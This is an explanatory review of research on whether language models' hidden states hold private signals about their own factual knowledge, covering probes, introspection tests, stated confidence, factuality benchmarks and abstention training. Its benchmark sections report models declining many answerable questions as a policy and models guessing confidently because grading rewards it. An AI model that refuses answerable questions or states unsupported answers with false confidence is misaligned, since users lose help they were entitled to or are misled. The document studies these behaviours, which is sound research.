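Anyone can guess that a language model will name the capital of France correctly and will probably get the birthplace of an obscure medieval bishop wrong. A probe trained on the model's hidden states can make the same guess, because those states encode the question. It would predict errors fairly well without detecting anything about which facts the model has stored. To show that hidden states contain information about what the model has stored, researchers have to compare the probe with an observer that sees only the question.

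### What the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several clues that a probe can find in the question. A model may be much better at some topics than others, so the topic alone predicts success. A guesser has a 50% chance on a question with two options and almost none on an open question. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will count "mathematics" as an error, and a probe can learn which kinds of question produce such errors.

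To measure the combined effect of these clues, the researchers used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million weights, which is too small to have stored many facts. They trained a classifier on its output to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. This outside observer reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions. The table compares it with a probe on Llama's hidden states, including on versions of the data that contain fewer clues.

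| Questions | Outside observer | Llama's hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, tested on new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka, without two-option questions | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA, without two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The probe's highest score came with its smallest advantage. On new topics both scores fell, but the outside observer's fell further.

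Even the last column probably overstates how much information is available only from Llama's hidden states. sBERT is a weak text encoder, and Llama may do better partly because it recognises famous names, as any well-read observer would. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) has the same limitation. It compared probes with classifiers that used only the question's words and a few simple features. On PopQA, the probe's accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than the best of these classifiers for Qwen3 1.7B, but 24.9 points higher for Llama 3.2 3B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the gain for Qwen3 4B was only 5.8 points. Kazei suspects the difference comes from post-training, because Llama 3's included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly.

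### Testing for privileged access

Privileged access is information about a model's own success that an outside observer with the same question cannot obtain. The term comes from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without watching their own behaviour. It also describes a case where a model only appears to have such access. After writing a sentence, a model can often report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But when asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting, and a different model that sees the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just as well.

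To test for privileged access to stored facts, researchers choose a target model and record which questions it answers correctly. They train one probe on the target's hidden states and another on the hidden states of a different model that has read the same questions. Both probes learn to predict the target's success, and the measure is

advantage = AUROC of the target's own probe − AUROC of the best outside probe.

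The outside probe is trained on the target's record of right and wrong answers, so it can detect that the target is weak on a topic such as opera. It can't directly detect whether the target's weights contain a particular fact.

A different test compares rival answers to one question, as Gekhman and colleagues did with the Volvo B58. This rules out question difficulty as an explanation, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same control on reasoning tasks. But it doesn't show that only the model itself has the information, since another model's hidden states might rank Volvo above BMW just as well.

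In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found no sign of privileged access in two large models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They trained each model to predict its own success and the other's on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the predictor could see the target's answer, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did, which the researchers attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. When they withheld the answer, the two did about equally well. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen reached 78.2% on the same task.

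However, Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always guessed "correct" would have scored about the same. Prediction accuracy on this task was therefore unlikely to reveal any private signal Llama had about its errors. MMLU also mixes recall with reasoning.

A record of past performance was a better guide to a model's errors than self-knowledge. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the results of eight models together, it predicted each model's correctness better than a copy trained on that model's results alone, raising AUROC by 0.041 on average. They conclude that predicting correctness is mostly a skill that carries over from one model to another.

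### How agreement between models hides a private signal

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons of this kind can miss a private signal because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's hidden states indicate that Gemma will recall a fact, Llama will probably recall it too, even though those states contain nothing about Llama's memory.

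Suppose that models A and B each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and agree on 80 of the questions. A researcher predicts A's success from B's hidden states, which perfectly reveal whether B will succeed. A's own hidden states correctly predict A's success only 80% of the time.

| Questions | Number | Correct predictions about A, from B's states | Correct predictions about A, from A's states |
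|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right or both wrong | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Only one model right | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Over all 100 questions the two probes look equally good, although only one has any information about A's memory. They differ sharply on the 20 questions where the models disagree. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes a related point about self-knowledge in general, which can only help to predict behaviour that differs between models. It estimates the share of variation that is specific to one model as

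1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With r = 0.9 and no noise (c = 1), only 19% of the variation is specific to the model.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes only on disagreements. On TriviaQA, these made up 1,588 to 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models.

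They still trained the probes on all the questions. Among the disagreements, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe trained only on those questions could learn to detect when B is right and predict the opposite for A. In the example, reversing the predictions from B's hidden states would change the score from 0 out of 20 to 20 out of 20, and B's hidden states would then seem to reveal what A had stored.

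### What remains when models disagree

On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its success better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's were slightly better than the others at predicting Gemma's success, but they were usually also the best outside predictor for Llama and Qwen. This suggests that they contain more useful information in general, not just more about Gemma.

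On the disagreements, the model's own probe did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The researchers put the advantage at about 5%, which is a share of the possible improvement:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC).

For example, if the outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50, closing 5% of the gap raises it to 0.525. The table gives approximate absolute scores for HotpotQA, averaged over layers and worked out from the gains and percentages that Ashuach and colleagues report. These scores are from a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3 32B as an outside observer.

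| Target model | All questions: own probe | All questions: best outside probe | Disagreements: own probe | Disagreements: best outside probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The probes ranked a random success above a random failure nearly 80% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 50% to 57% of the time on disagreements. Gemma's own probe did about as well as guessing there, and it beat the best outside probe only because that probe did slightly worse than guessing.

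An outside probe can fall below chance if it partly tracks its own model's success, as B's did in the example. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from this handicap rather than from extra information about the target. The handicap would be evidence that hidden states contain something specific to their own model, but it makes the size of the advantage harder to interpret.

The gains were similar on the other factual datasets. For the three smaller models, they averaged 0.015 to 0.034 across layers, and seven of the nine remained statistically significant when Qwen3 32B was added as an observer. At the best layer, the gains were between 0.03 and 0.08, but the models' own probes still had AUROCs below 0.6. Qwen3 32B showed a significant gain on two of the three datasets.

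Such low scores have several possible explanations. Questions that divide models of similar size are often borderline, so chance may decide which model gets them right. The grader checked each reply for a listed form of the answer, so some apparent disagreements may be between two correct replies, one of which used an unlisted form. Training on all the questions also rewards a probe mainly for detecting general difficulty, so the probe may give too little weight to a weak private signal, in which case the experiment underestimates that signal.

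The pattern across layers supports a link between recall and the advantage of a model's own hidden states. On factual questions, there was no advantage in the early layers. It appeared at around layers 10 to 15 and grew towards the later layers, which fits the evidence that middle layers carry stored facts from the name to the end of the question. In mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth. Outside probes usually did better on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but the pairs of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of these.

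The private signal may still reflect familiarity with the topic. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, introduced by a phrase such as "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the target's hidden states for the resulting sentence. The new probes kept 54% of the original probes' advantage over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Much of the overall signal can therefore be recovered from the topics alone. If one model was trained on much more text about a footballer than other models were, its hidden states could reveal this without showing whether it has stored the footballer's birthplace.

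For larger models, the closest evidence comes from their stated confidence. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models from leading developers whether they could answer questions from SQuAD without the accompanying Wikipedia passages. The average of all the models' judgements predicted GPT-4o's success slightly better than GPT-4o's own repeated judgements did, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. For Claude 3 Haiku, the AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.62. This suggests that a model's statements about what it can answer contain little information that other models' judgements don't, though its hidden states could hold more.

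### The dispute over introspection

The disagreement about correctness is part of a wider dispute over whether models can introspect. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) argue that they can, at least on simple tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own replies to a prompt, such as the second character, without first writing the reply. They then trained GPT-4o on the same records to predict Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, such as predicting properties of a story.

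One suggested explanation is self-simulation, in which a model internally works out what it would reply and then identifies the relevant property of that reply. A model could similarly judge whether it knows a fact by starting to retrieve the answer and using the strength of what it retrieves to estimate whether it is likely to succeed. It would not need a separate record of what its weights contain.

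Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best only because the other models are so different from it. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked each model which sentence in a pair was grammatical, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from how similar the models were.

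This objection also applies to *Masked by Consensus*, whose three main models come from different companies and presumably learned from different text. The hidden states of a model trained much like Llama might predict Llama's success as well as Llama's own do. The information would then not be exclusive to Llama, but it could still be useful because it would reflect what that training had left in the weights, which no one could learn from the question alone.

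Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard for tests of introspection. Passing must require privileged access, so clues in the input can't be enough. The test must also show that the model performs second-order computation, meaning that it represents something about its own states and doesn't merely use them. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state exceeds a certain size. Its reports could be accurate without it monitoring its states in this stronger sense.

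They applied the input condition to an experiment on factual beliefs. Its prompts contradicted a fact the model had stored, for example by supporting Rome as the capital of France. Given 30 examples, the model had to predict how strongly its layers favoured each answer, on a three-level scale. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Probes that received only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them, were right 50% to 57% of the time. The probes had a larger training set, drawn from 450 examples, but their success shows that the task doesn't require access to the model's beliefs.

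By these standards, the experiment by Ashuach and colleagues provides modest evidence of privileged access. It provides no evidence of second-order computation, because an external classifier reads the signal. Tests of self-knowledge on other subjects have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two models with about eight billion weights predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations from stronger models did.

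### Why facts are the likeliest place for a private signal

Whether a model solves an arithmetic problem depends largely on the problem's structure, which any other model can read. The same seems to be true of some visual skills. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), probes of a model's own hidden states revealed no more about its weaknesses than probes of other models' hidden states.

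Whether a model retains a fact depends more on chance when the fact is rare. For example, whether the weights have kept a footballer's birthplace depends on how often the training text stated it and what else training stored in the same weights. Two models may both represent the footballer as obscure, while only one of them can recall the birthplace. An observer can't tell which one from the question alone, but retrieving the birthplace changes the hidden states of the model that has it.

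The correct answer to a question, such as where Obama was born, does not depend on which model is asked. A model's hidden states can therefore reveal, at most, what that model has stored and how strongly it favours an answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's own judgement by selecting cases in which a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Signals derived from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. A private signal of what the model has stored and favours could reveal a missing fact but would help much less with a falsehood the model has learned.

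For models with seven to nine billion weights, the measured private signal is small. It adds a few hundredths of AUROC on questions where the models differ, and is too weak to detect reliably on ordinary question sets. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports gains of similar size, 0.008 to 0.076, from a related signal, the information about correctness in the hidden states that no adjustment of the model's output probabilities could recover.

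A probe at the words of the answer might find more, since Orgad and colleagues found the strongest correctness signal there and Ashuach and colleagues probed only at the end of the question. But an outside model would then be given the answer too. If it had stored the fact, it could use it to detect the error, as Qwen apparently did when it judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama could.

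## What models say about what they know

People who use a commercial model see only its words, which may be an answer, a refusal or a claim such as "I'm 90% sure". They can't probe its hidden states, so internal signals help them only if those signals affect what the model writes.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced two measures that researchers still use. P(True) estimates the probability that a particular answer is right. After answering a question, the model sees the question again with its answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". P(IK), short for "I know", estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before it proposes any answer.

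The researchers tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, most values were close to 50%, but with 20 examples they were reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. If the question was who the third US president was, the attempts might include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, showing which answer the model gives most often.

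The researchers obtained P(IK) by sampling 30 answers to each question and training the model to predict the share that were right. The model gave this prediction through an added output, separate from its text. The table gives AUROCs for how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model could usually answer from those it couldn't.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
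|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

What the model learned from trivia only partly carried over to other tasks. Calibration got worse by more than ranking did. For example, when the model was trained on trivia alone, its P(IK) was low for all the story-completion questions.

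P(IK) is also closer to a probe than to a statement, because the model never states it in text. The researchers had tried training the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments didn't show the benefits they had hoped for on new tasks. They acknowledged that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general. When they compared two equally capable models trained on different text, each predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other's.

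### Fact benchmarks at the end of 2026

Current models can decline factual questions, so benchmarks now measure how often they decline as well as how often they are right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and two further measures:

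net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

The hallucination rate therefore measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, counting only the questions it didn't get right.

A more accurate model can have a higher hallucination rate. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered 40% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 4%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions it didn't get right, was 40/44, or 91%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, so it answered 22% wrongly, 18 percentage points fewer than Gemini 3 Pro, and its hallucination rate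 was 22/45, or 49%.

The same calculation works for later models that led the accuracy ranking. Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 later.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
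| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 declined or partly answered about the same share of questions as Fable 5.1. Its lower hallucination rate therefore seems to come from knowing more answers rather than declining more often, although the two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable.

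OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 on the earlier version, about the same as Fable 5.1. It was not among the top three for accuracy, so its accuracy was at most 65% and its hallucination rate at most about 60%.

Two models in Google's Gemini 4 family, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Neither is in the top three for net score, so each answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least 13 more right answers than either of them, and about eight to eleven more wrong ones.

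A model can easily get a low rate without knowing much, because one that declined every question would score 0%. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion weights.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* is a version of a Google benchmark with 1,000 short questions. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Epoch reports the percentage correct but no hallucination rate. Until August 2026, Epoch gave models only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch now tells models that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. With this change, the models it retested declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%. Most refusals therefore reflected a policy about when to answer, since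 the models could guess when asked to.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame confident errors partly on how developers grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Most tests favour guessing over answering "I don't know", because only the guess has a chance of earning a point.

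Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a penalty. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × penalty.

If declining scores zero and wrong answers carry no penalty, the expected score for guessing is p, the probability that the guess is correct, so guessing is always at least as good as declining. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score for guessing is then (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t.

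| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold for answering in their instructions. They think new hallucination tests would do little while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

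AA-Omniscience's net score is equivalent to a penalty of 1, so it rewards any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than declining every question. (A model told about the heavier penalty might decline more often.)

Google's own score for SimpleQA Verified also discourages guessing only up to a point. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the right answers among all questions and the right answers among those attempted, which simplifies to

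F = 2 × share right / (1 + share attempted).

One more guess raises this score on average if its chance of being right is greater than half the current score. A model with a score of 0.6 would therefore gain by guessing whenever the guess had more than a 30% chance of being right.

This argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much that reward shapes any model's behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of Epoch's questions even though its developer faces the same benchmarks as other developers, so a developer can train against the incentive. A penalty also helps only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. If the weights give a right date and 45 wrong ones the same score, no threshold can separate them.

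### Where the signal gets lost

A model may state a falsehood confidently because its hidden states contain no sign of the error. Sometimes they do contain a sign, but the model's words don't reflect it. The words may have reflected it before later training changed how the model answers. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare a probe of the hidden states with what the model says on the same questions, ideally before and after that training.

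Cheang and colleagues found that when an error rests on a strong false association, such as the belief that Obama was born in Chicago, the model's hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers. These errors therefore come closest to having no signal that the answer is wrong, and better wording or grading can't reveal a difference that the model doesn't represent.

For many other errors, a signal exists but the model's words convey it poorly. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with a linear probe in two models trained to reason before answering. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions and read the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are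 right, the gap for that group is 0.30. The table gives the results for Qwen3 14B.

| Questions | Answers that were right | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-Open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's stated confidence was much too high, especially on hard questions. It also ranked answers less well than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.81 against the probe's 0.91 on EntityQuestions, and 0.71 against 0.83 on NQ-Open. Both of the model's scores are above the chance level of 0.5, so its statements carried some information about its errors. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of graded answers, while the model had no such training in stating its confidence. The comparison is also slightly inexact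 because the model gave no usable number in 28% of its NQ-Open answers.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the best probe beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. However, most of the information missing from stated confidence may be available in the model's outputs. Li and colleagues found that hidden states add little to a detector that already has the model's output probabilities and the agreement between its answers.

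Stated confidence may partly measure something other than the chance of being right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes research on several models in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. The paper also describes a result in which the direction in the hidden states that predicts accuracy was almost at right angles to the one behind stated confidence, so changing one would have little effect on the other.

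*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that a model's decision to abstain depended on internal confidence, but not on any special access to whether the answer was correct. In that experiment, the internal signal was a poor guide to errors, since the hidden states just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The information they held about correctness did not help predict abstention beyond what two measures of confidence already captured.

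A refusal can also depend on a cue in the question. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3 1.7B, including 153 about obscure facts that had probably appeared in its training data, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. The model declined none of these 153 and got about two-thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year.

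Kazei then found directions in the hidden states that controlled these refusals. Steering away from refusal turned most of the refusals into false answers but did not change answers that had been correct. The directions therefore seem to control how a reply begins rather than what the model knows. Making the model start with the usual opening of a refusal, without steering, produced a complete refusal about a third of the time, as often as steering towards refusal did.

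Later training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models became badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions after training on human preferences. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly over the options, largely restored calibration on three sets of questions. The training had therefore exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information it carried about which answers were likely to be right.

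In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward for right answers and a penalty for everything else, including refusals. The models answered more accurately, but their own confidence signals often became weaker. A new probe, trained on the altered hidden states, separated right from wrong answers about as well as before the training. The hidden states therefore still held information that the models' own confidence no longer reflected as well.

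### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Training a model on question-and-answer pairs may teach it to answer questions even when it hasn't stored the facts, if the pairs include facts it never stored. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with Google's PaLM 2-S.

They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. If it never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

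The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8% as the model learned the rest. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy across all the runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model had learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown fact thus did slightly more harm than learning a known one did good.

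Training only on unknown facts reduced accuracy the most. By the end of training, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Accuracy also fell for kinds of facts that didn't appear in the training set. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of answering without support from its stored knowledge.

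A follow-up by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, suggests a different main cause. They reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on facts the model already knew but that weren't in the training set first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. It didn't fall when the training set contained only known facts.

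The researchers then taught models invented facts about two kinds of subject. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a made-up city in Greece, and others had random codes for names. The more facts a model learned about realistic names, the more it forgot, while even a million facts about random codes did almost no harm. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model could give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Both kinds of subject should have caused similar forgetting if the model were only learning a habit of answering. New facts apparently disturb stored ones that the model represents in a similar way.

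This finding gives some errors a different explanation. If fine-tuning has damaged the record of a fact, the model isn't answering despite a signal that the fact is missing, because the fact was there until training disturbed it. But Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model had answered correctly before, so their experiments don't show whether fine-tuning also makes models more likely to guess about facts they never learned.

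The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. This reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers also preserved the known facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

### The cost of teaching models to abstain

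Gekhman and colleagues also tried changing the label of every unknown training fact to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when it answered everything.

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. TruthRL, for example, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. A model can look more reliable just by answering fewer questions, so Zhang and colleagues compared the error rates of such methods at the same coverage, the share of questions that a system answers.

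Researchers compared TruthRL with an external filter that withholds any answer whose confidence score is below a threshold. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the filter withholds 25 answers. If 84% of the withheld answers are wrong, the filter removes 21 errors and four correct answers. That leaves 19 errors among 75 answers, an error rate of about 25%. If only 59% of the withheld answers are wrong, about 25 errors remain and the error rate is about 34%.

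These percentages are close to what the researchers measured, averaged over three models and three sets of questions:

| Method | Share of declined questions that the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.3% |
| Filter using the answer's probability | 59.5% |
| Filter using the variety of meanings among sampled answers | 84.6% |

The original model had correctly answered about one in six of the questions that TruthRL declined. A good filter made this mistake just as often. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, but only because its training had also made the model better at answering.

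Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy alone and left the decision to abstain to a probe. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the average error rate with the probe was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning, an older method that trains models on "I don't know" labels. The probe did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons, but a developer can adjust the probe's threshold at any time. The approach also weakens the case against grading that rewards guessing, since it is acceptable for a model to learn to guess if a separate filter withholds its weakest guesses.

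Researchers disagree about how far the reward can control abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the balance between accuracy and errors. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL's coverage barely moved when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Even after successful training, abstention may transfer poorly between domains, and further fine-tuning can erode it, according to evidence cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which compared training against a confidence filter in Qwen3 14B, likewise does not treat progress in choosing which answers to give as evidence that a model will abstain reliably on new datasets.

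### Training a model to state a probe's score

Developers can train a model to report the confidence that a probe estimates from its hidden states, instead of training it to decline. Xi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each training question, each with the model's reasoning and stated confidence. They replaced each stated number with the probe's score and left the answer unchanged. They then discarded examples whose wording no longer fitted the number and trained the base version of the model on the rest.

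On trivia questions, this method reduced Qwen3 14B's calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024. On the other three sets of questions, the average error fell from 0.542 to 0.113, or to 0.099 when every answer to a question received the same average score. The method needs the probe only during training, so it can help users who see only text. The model also doesn't have to decline anything, because users can choose how much confidence they require.

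Xi and colleagues also tried replacing the probe's score with the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. This share was a better estimate of accuracy, but using it produced a less well-calibrated model. They argue that the share varies in ways the hidden states don't reflect, so the model can only memorise those differences, whereas the probe's score depends on information the model already represents.

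The method is also limited by the probe, which ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of only 0.65, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. In one training example, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow, but the probe lowered the confidence only to 66%.
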